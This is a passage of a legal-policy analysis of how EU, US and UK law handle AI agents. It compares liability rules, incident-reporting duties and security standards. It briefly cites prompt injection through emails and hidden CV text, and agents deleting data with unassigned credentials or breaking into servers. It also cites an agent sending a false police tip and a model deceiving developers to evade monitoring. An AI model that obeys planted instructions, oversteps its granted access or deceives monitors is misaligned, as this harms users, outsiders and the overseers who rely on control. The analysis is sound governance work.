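The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap on cybersecurity. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the law presumes that it also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration covers them. This saves the provider from doing the same work twice, but it could leave a gap if an assessment designed for ordinary software overlooks attacks on the model.

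### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning, its effects on connected products, and the safety requirements that apply to it, expressly including cybersecurity requirements. A security weakness can therefore make a product defective, just as a faulty brake can.

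Suppose a browser agent deletes a user's family photos because a stranger emailed it instructions, as in the attack on Comet. The user could argue that an agent sold for reading email should not follow senders' instructions. The maker could not reduce its liability by pointing out that a stranger caused part of the harm. If the agent also breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court would presume that it was defective unless the maker proved otherwise.

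A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, because researchers have described it in detail for years.

The directive also extends makers' liability to defects that arise after a product's release, for as long as they control the product, for instance by updating it. Previously, they could avoid liability for such defects. A provider that can patch its agent remotely may now have to pay for harm caused by a bad update or by the lack of a necessary security update.

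Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The loss of Nick Davidov's 15 years of family photos would qualify, though Apple helped him recover them, which would leave little to compensate. The loss of PocketOS's customer database would not qualify.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over negligence, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules, partly because of the summer's break-ins. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market.

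### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm builds a web-based agent on OpenAI's model and sells it to employers. The agent reads applications, ranks candidates and emails rejections. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, so the software firm, as system provider, will have all the duties described above, from risk management to recall.

The Act exempts some systems on the sensitive list that perform only minor tasks, which might include an agent that only books interviews. Agents that profile people do not qualify. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

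The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. The amendment left the dates for monitoring and incident reports unchanged, so those duties have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are among those postponed, so there is probably nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

An agent already on the market by then can be exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also points out. A provider that sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model under the same exemption. This exemption could be long for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but for an agent it might end with the next change of underlying model. That gives the provider a reason to keep an old model in service or to describe a large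 change as a small one.

Until December 2027, job applicants depend mainly on older law for protection. Data protection rules restrict fully automated decisions, and discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a person or a machine does it. The AI Act's transparency rules have also applied since August, so a candidate whom the agent interviews by chat should know that it is an AI system.

Two failures show how the future duties would work. In the first, the agent ranks women lower than equally qualified men. This is a fault in ordinary use, and the provider must report it because it breaches rules that protect fundamental rights. In the second, an applicant hides white text in a CV that tells the agent to rank it first. The agent should resist this under Article 15(5). If it fails and another applicant loses an interview, that may not count as a serious incident, so there may be no duty to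 tell the regulator that the trick works.

### An agent that writes code

Suppose another company sells a coding agent that customers install on their own computers. It edits files, runs commands and sends finished code to a live service. Writing software is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so the agent is normally not high-risk. The only AI Act rules that Nannini and colleagues list for it are the transparency rules of Article 50. They also list the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into products with digital elements.

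The agent is probably such a product too, because customers install it. If so, its maker must already report attacks that exploit its flaws, and must meet the full security requirements from December 2027. A purely web-based service like the screening agent generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

The coding agent's maker therefore has security duties but hardly any reliability duties. If a planted instruction in a code library makes the agent leak passwords, the maker has 24 hours to give an early warning. If the agent deletes a customer's live database by mistake, as happened to PocketOS, no attacker has exploited anything. The maker might still have to report the deletion as a severe security incident, but could argue that an agent's own error is not one.

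| Duty | Type | Screening agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (AI Act, Article 50) | Product | Now | Now |
| Risk management, accuracy and robustness (Articles 9 and 15(1)–(4)) | Product | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Resistance to attack (Article 15(5)) | Security | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Correction and recall (Article 20) | Product | From 2 December 2027 | None |
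| Monitoring and serious-incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Product | In practice from 2 December 2027 | None |
| Adversarial testing and protection of the model (Article 55) | Security | Now, for the model's provider | Now, for the model's provider |
| Incident reports about the model (Article 55) | Product | Now, for the model's provider | Now, for the model's provider |
| Reports of exploited flaws (Cyber Resilience Act) | Security | Probably none | Now |
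| Secure design and updates (Cyber Resilience Act) | Security, enforced as product law | Probably none | From 11 December 2027 |
| Compensation without proof of fault (Product Liability Directive) | Product, but weak security counts as a defect | If marketed after 9 December 2026 | If marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The rows for Article 55 apply only if the underlying model has systemic risk. The dates for the screening agent apply only if its provider first sells or significantly changes it after December 2027.

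These rules leave some harms from both agents uncovered. A business that loses its data cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, and neither can a rejected applicant, because the directive does not cover discrimination. They would need a contract or another law. Neither agent's maker has a specific duty to count how often the agent exceeds its instructions without causing serious harm, although those near misses would be the best early evidence of misaligned behaviour. Only the rules for models address loss of control, so the company that chooses an agent's tools may never have to assess that risk.

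### Rules for fixed products

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly assigned roles. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. For example, an employer might buy a general office agent to sort email and then ask it to rank job applicants, a use its provider never intended or assessed.

Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so here the employer would have to do the risk management and conformity assessment. The original provider must supply information to help, and the 2026 amendment added fines for failing to. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance, which would leave the employer responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

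Responsibility for supervision is also split. The amendment gives the AI Office sole charge of most agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for Codex. When Cursor runs on Anthropic's Claude, national authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would have needed evidence about the agent, the model, and Railway's interface.

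Gardhouse and colleagues also object that regulators check on agents only intermittently. The amended Act partly answers this objection. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to give it access to an agent and to keep all relevant data, even before opening a formal investigation. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them continuously, and national authorities supervise those providers. None of this lets a regulator stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task, but the deployer is better placed to do that.

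The criticism is hardest to answer for powerful agents with no listed use. The law currently regulates a program that ranks CVs more strictly than an agent with administrator access to a company's servers. The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight areas that the Act already names, and software development is not one of them. Covering coding agents as such would probably take another amendment.

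### When does a changed agent need a new check?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A new version of the model is easy to recognise as a change, but changes in an agent that keeps notes between sessions are harder to recognise because it can start to behave differently without any update.

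Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A provider that does not know what has changed cannot tell whether the original assessment covered the change or whether the agent still complies.

Under current law, providers can respond by planning for the change. The Act does not count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. The Commission likewise advises providers to anticipate in their risk management how a system will evolve. The provider of the screening agent could allow it to remember each employer's preferred interview times but not which candidates were hired. The provider could also keep the agent's set of tools fixed and rerun the same tests after every update.

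Tracing drift takes data as well as planning. Suppose the agent shortlisted 20% of female applicants when the provider assessed it, and the rate then falls to 17% although the applicants are just as good. With 500 women a month, the standard error of the monthly rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A result this low would occur by chance in about one month in 20, so the first month proves little. After three months and 1,500 applicants, the standard error is about 1 point, and the probability of getting such a result by chance falls to roughly 1 in 500. Few employers hire on that scale, so the provider would have to combine results from many customers, who may each have configured the agent differently.

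Combining the two raises the question of when two copies are the same system, which Ferrario (2026) examines in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. Ferrario argues that the Act uses substantial modification to test whether one system remains the same over time, but has no test of its own for comparing two systems at the same moment. The July amendment makes this gap more important because its exemption for older systems covers further units of the same "type and model", and two employers' agents may share a model but differ in their instructions, memory and tools.

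Ferrario proposes comparing systems by their purpose and by how well they meet stated requirements, such as accuracy and fairness. Providers would have to describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test. That would help an inspector decide whether evidence about one employer's agent applies to another's. But Ferrario's criterion seems too strict for daily use, because it treats a system as the same over time only if its level of trustworthiness stays the same. A small drop in accuracy should usually lead to a repair under Article 20, without anyone having to decide whether the agent is now a new system.

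Nannini and colleagues are therefore right about untraceable drift, but their conclusion excludes fewer agents than it may seem to, because a provider can limit what an agent remembers and record what it does. If the provider cannot explain why an agent's hiring decisions have changed, a rule that keeps the agent off the market serves its purpose.

### Certificates that expire

Mayoral-Vilches criticizes the Cyber Resilience Act on different grounds. Under the Act, a maker assesses a product's conformity when it goes on the market, and again only after a substantial modification. But AI agents can now search for flaws cheaply and quickly, so a product with no known exploitable flaws in January may have several in February, even if nobody has changed it.

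Mayoral-Vilches separates two effects of AI on security. The first is that makers will receive many more reports of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can cope with this, because it lets makers deal with the most dangerous flaws first. The second is that attackers will exploit flaws before makers can fix them, and a duty to repair flaws "without delay" is little help against such attacks. In data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025.

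Those figures include only flaws for which an exploit exists. Attackers ignore many others, so the median does not mean that they exploit a typical flaw on the day it becomes public. But the fall is too large to dismiss, and even without the exact numbers, it is clear that the certificate loses value.

*Certifying Ghosts* concerns agents that attack other products and doesn't address the security of agents as products, but its argument applies there too. A screening agent might resist every planted instruction its testers know in January but fail against a new one in February. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 likewise resisted fixed attacks better than it resisted an attacker that adapted.

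Current law supplements the certificate with continuing duties. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to handle new flaws and update their risk assessments throughout the support period. It also lets authorities act against a compliant product that still presents a significant cybersecurity risk. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker that still controls its product can be liable for failing to supply a security update. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have consistent cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, so a provider whose agent was hijacked could not defend itself merely by producing last year's test results.

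These replies answer the legal objection better than the practical one, because they keep the maker responsible after the sale but do not ensure that a repair arrives before an attack. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous assessment in which AI defenders protect the product. He reports that attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower fully compromised the machines when they were undefended, but were contained when an AI defender was present. Two demonstrations are thin evidence for redesigning a law, and both come from Alias Robotics, which develops such defenders.

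Regulators could adopt the more modest part of the proposal without new legislation. The technical standards for both Acts, which are still being prepared, could require makers to repeat adversarial tests at set intervals and whenever a new kind of attack appears. For agents, the standards could also require limits on permissions that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds, since such limits lose less of their value as attackers improve.

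## How does United States law combine the two?

The United States has no federal statute written for AI agents. Victims can sue under general product and negligence law, prosecutors can use a hacking law written for people, and California requires the largest developers to report the most serious incidents. Most other measures are bills, voluntary commitments or demands from the White House.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Whether this approach works depends on what courts will hold the creators liable for.

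### Chatbots as products

American courts have often hesitated to apply product liability to words and software. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although readers had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed a product liability case against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who used its Character.AI app, died by suicide. Conway ruled that the app counts as a product where a claim concerns its design, such as missing age checks, but not where the claim concerns the ideas the app expresses. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

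The ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Conway's distinction between a product's design and the ideas it expresses should still help people harmed by agents. A chatbot's design is hard to separate from what it tells a user, but that difficulty does not arise when an agent causes harm through an action that expresses no idea, such as deleting a database.

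### Three liability bills

Congress is considering several ways to settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers. It mixes two standards of liability. Claims about a system's design or warnings would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, while a separate claim would cover products in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

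The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would hold a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc. This resembles negligence, because a developer that set reasonable limits could avoid liability even if its agent broke into a company.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft in October 2026, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This is a stricter form of strict liability than most product law applies to design defects.

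Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's system even though the agent's developer had isolated, monitored and tested it as well as anyone could. The hospital would probably lose under the Hawley–Murphy bill and win under Trahan's draft. If the developer had left the agent connected to the internet by mistake, the hospital would have a good case under either.

### Weil's liability gap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

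The gap arises because liability usually requires a person who did something wrong. An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and a developer whose agent attacks a stranger's server may not have intended the attack. An employer must usually pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, but that rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong. The victim can still sue for negligence, but must show that the developer itself was careless. If the developer took reasonable care, the victim bears the loss.

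Weil (2026), *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, aims to make AI companies answer both for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, developed three ways to strengthen liability: strict liability, larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

Under strict liability, people who blast rock must pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful, because blasting is uncommon and remains dangerous when done well. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that building the most advanced AI belongs in the same legal category of "abnormally dangerous" activities. Courts could adopt this view without a new statute, but they are not required to.

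A narrower version would make developers liable only when an agent does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. S 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill that did not pass that year, took this approach for injuries to people who were not using the model. The rule would close the gap directly, but courts would have to decide what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place. That is easy when the agent commits a break-in, but harder when it manages thousands of bank accounts at once.

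Strict liability cannot fully deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but victims can collect at most $500 billion, so the company's expected liability is only $500 million a year. The company has no financial reason to spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion a year in expected damage.

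Punitive damages could make up the difference by charging more for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In the example, the company escapes $9.5 billion of expected liability each year. If its practices also have a 10% chance each year of causing a minor accident, the extra charge per accident would have to be

$9.5 billion / 0.1 = $95 billion

This is hard to reconcile with existing law. Punitive damages normally punish malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, the award would be 1,900 times the loss. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

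Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available for medium-sized losses, though no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safety work.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, and that it is too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state law would replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern about differing state rules supports a single federal standard at least as well as it supports no standard at all.

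It would also be difficult to decide which companies a special rule should cover. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that AI can be hard to distinguish in practice from older software. If strict liability applied only to AI, a company might owe compensation when its agent deletes data but not when an ordinary script deletes the same data. A rule limited to the most capable models would reduce this problem but leave out many of the agents people use at work.

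Negligence might also be enough for incidents like those of 2026. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty testing environments and says years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. If so, a victim should be able to prove carelessness. But in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. The answer may change as developers improve, because better precautions would prevent many break-ins but make negligence harder to prove in the rest.

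ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two alternatives. Companies could receive immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, or a no-fault scheme, similar to workers' compensation, could compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. The no-fault scheme would help victims who can't reconstruct what an agent did, but something else would have to pressure developers to be careful.

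### Executive orders and a voluntary accord

On the security side, the White House has mostly asked for cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can use the same model.

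Under the White House's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, even when the systems are far less capable than the term suggests. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That definition could matter if later rules use it to decide which companies have duties.

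Executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate accord on the same day. They agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
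- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

This structure comes from corporate auditing and could catch both faults and security weaknesses. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

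The accord may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised outside audits but never commissioned any would take a legal risk. The FTC would find it much harder to pursue a company that carried out the audits badly.

### Is the October demand binding?

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". It said this process "is not optional". The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

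The demand looks legally weak. The statement cites no statute, sets no penalty, and does not specify which events count as incidents or how many hours "immediately" allows. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but a president generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

The government could have tried to make the demand binding by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Biden used that law in a 2023 order to require reports from companies training very large models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The October statement invoked no comparable power.

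Companies still have reasons to comply. The task force's leaders include the chair of the FTC and a senior Pentagon official, so a developer that ignored them could face an investigation or lose government work. Gold calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI firms. Such pressure works best on companies that want federal contracts, and it depends on who is in office.

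The task force began turning the demand into a procedure on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

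In November the task force discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force has also proposed limiting regulatory liability for companies that report incidents.

### A federal definition of misaligned action

The day after that first meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the government's most detailed guidance on agents that act against their instructions. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

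The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits that its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the incident need not affect an outsider. Incidents caused primarily by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor are excluded, because an adversary directed the agent's actions. A control incident originates in the AI system, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system.

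This is close to the third category that seems necessary for misaligned actions. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent was confused or reckless, only whether it crossed a limit without instructions to do so. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Claudius's sale of metal cubes at a loss would not, because setting prices was its job.

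The operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so someone has to rule out prompt injection before classifying the event. A company that waited for that answer before reporting would miss the period when a warning is most useful.

Most of the preparations come from security practice. Under the guidance, operators should give agents the least access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and limit communication between agents. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The guidance covers near misses too, which the agencies define as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that collecting near-miss reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them,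 much as post-market surveillance does for products.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public, but following them is voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One practice would help victims a little, by having developers set up channels for outsiders to report that an agent has reached their systems.

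### Export controls on models

Export controls are binding, unlike the October demand. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and violations can lead to large fines or prison.

In January 2025 the department extended these controls to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The rule covered the most powerful closed models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

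The department can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 for advanced chips bound for China. Officials can use the same method to restrict one developer's models, such as Anthropic's Claude, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. This method is fast, but the public may not see the reasons, and competitors with similar models may face no restriction.

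Export law is poorly suited to hosted AI. A foreign customer who uses Claude over the internet never receives its weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export of that software. Export controls on weights therefore address copying and transfer more clearly than customer misuse. They also don't address domestic attacks, such as an agent in California breaking into a server in Texas.

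### Security bills in Congress

Three bills would give agencies more specific security roles. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of their actions and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

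An inventory is useful because a company can't revoke the access of an agent it doesn't know about. The bill would mostly help deployers, who could then trace an action to a particular agent. It would do less for a third party whose system someone else's agent has entered.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would direct the FTC to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents and assess their security. This resembles third-party conformity assessment, applied to security. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Such an order would work like a compulsory recall, except that officials could issue it before the model had harmed anyone.

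| Proposal | Status | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Product liability, partly fault-based |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill | Liability for failing to set reasonable limits on hacking |
| CLAIM Act | House draft | Liability without fault |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | House bill | Security standards, voluntary for most |
| AI AGENT Act | Senate bill | Independent vetting of agent companies |
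| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Power to slow or shut down models |

None of these is law. Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session, although the Stop Rogue AI Act has support from security companies such as Palo Alto Networks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the security of unreleased model weights, including against insiders, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. SB 53 therefore applies both kinds of regulation through one document, though it lets the developer choose most of the measures.

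SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. California therefore compares AI conduct with human crimes, as Weil's argument does, but only for harms on this scale, and it uses the comparison to require planning and reports, not to give victims a new right to compensation.

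Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

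The last of these needs no injury, so it covers some near misses. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June would have suited misaligned agents better, because it covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

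| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

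California also requires developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general enforces the law in both states. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of that revenue, so the publicity may deter more than the fine.

A duty to monitor agents' outside actions would have helped more than either deadline in the case of Anthropic's false police tip. According to Hoefer, an agent sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, when neither deadline would have started to run.

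### Attempts to displace state law

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The government needs a statute from Congress or a court ruling to do that.

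SB 53 offers a less hostile way for a federal standard to take the place of California's reporting rule. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The three agencies' guidance might one day qualify, but its voluntary practices would first need firm deadlines. A federal standard would also have to cover at least the incidents that California covers, so the federal government could not use this process to replace the state's rule with a weaker one.

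### When an agent breaks in during a test

Suppose a large California developer tests an agent's hacking skills in December 2026. A configuration mistake leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a small company's server and copies several hundred customers' records, but no one is hurt.

The developer probably has no legal duty to report this to California. The agent stole no model weights, and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The deception category might apply if the agent had tricked its monitors in a way that revealed a greater danger, but not if it openly attacked the wrong target. New York's law would not apply until January, and even then its 72-hour deadline would apply only if the event met a similarly high threshold.

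The Super Intelligence Force would expect the developer to report immediately to the federal government, and the agencies' guidance would call for it to warn the company too. A developer that had signed the accord would find it awkward to refuse. But without a statute requiring the report or the warning, a developer that kept quiet would mainly risk political retaliation and bad publicity.

The small company may have a clearer legal duty than the developer. Every state requires businesses to notify people when certain personal data leaks, and that duty generally falls on the business that holds the data. The company might therefore have to notify its customers about a break-in it did not cause, but they will hear from it only if it notices the break-in or someone tells it.

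The company would also pay first for the investigation, the repairs and the letters, and would need to sue to recover the money. As with the 2026 break-ins, it would probably have to prove negligence, because the developer had not sold the agent. The company could point to the open connection and the federal guidance. Courts often accept published standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even when following them is voluntary.

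Even a strong negligence case might fail because of the type of loss. Many states limit negligence claims for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Courts disagree about whether copied or corrupted data counts as damaged property, so two companies that lost the same amount could get different results in different states.

The pending bills would change the answer to different degrees. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the company would argue that a developer testing hacking skills with an open connection had not set reasonable limits. Under Trahan's draft, the company would not need to prove carelessness if the final text covers agents still in testing. If a customer had instead been running a released agent, the company would also face the question of whether to blame the business that used the model or the one that built it, which Stanciuc describes as unsettled.

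## How do the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Singapore combine them?

Of these four countries, only China makes companies file AI services with the government before release. South Korea has a binding AI law with light penalties. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement and is still reviewing its liability law. Singapore has published voluntary advice specifically about AI agents.

### United Kingdom

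The United Kingdom has no general AI law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them. The main law on defective products is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets consumers claim for injury and some property damage without proving fault. Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, so someone whose AI agent deleted their files would struggle to show that downloaded software is a product or that lost data is damaged property.

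In October 2026, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed changing both points. Under the proposals in *Product liability*, AI systems would count as products whether they come on a device or by download, and people could claim for destroyed or corrupted data.

Claimants normally have to prove that a product was defective, which is hard when only the maker holds the system's records. The Commission therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, along with a way of sharing the risk, for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". Once the presumption applied, the maker would have to show that the product was not defective. Matt Shumer probably would not have needed the presumption, because OpenAI publicly explained how its model came to delete home directories. It would matter more to a patient harmed by a diagnostic program that showed no obvious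 error. Lawyers will argue over what counts as "exceptional", since almost any language model failure is hard to trace to its cause.

The proposals also cover products that change after supply. Courts currently judge whether a product was defective when the maker supplied it, and the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) warned that this may leave people with no claim for defects that emerge later. Claims also expire ten years after supply. Under the proposals, a substantial modification by the producer would restart that period. If a company supplied an agent in 2028 and substantially modified it in 2031, the deadline would move from 2038 to 2041. The limit would be 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

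None of this is law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send its recommendations to Parliament late that year. In March, the Department for Business and Trade (2026) opened a separate consultation on product safety. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes planned responsibilities for monitoring products, reporting problems and correcting them.

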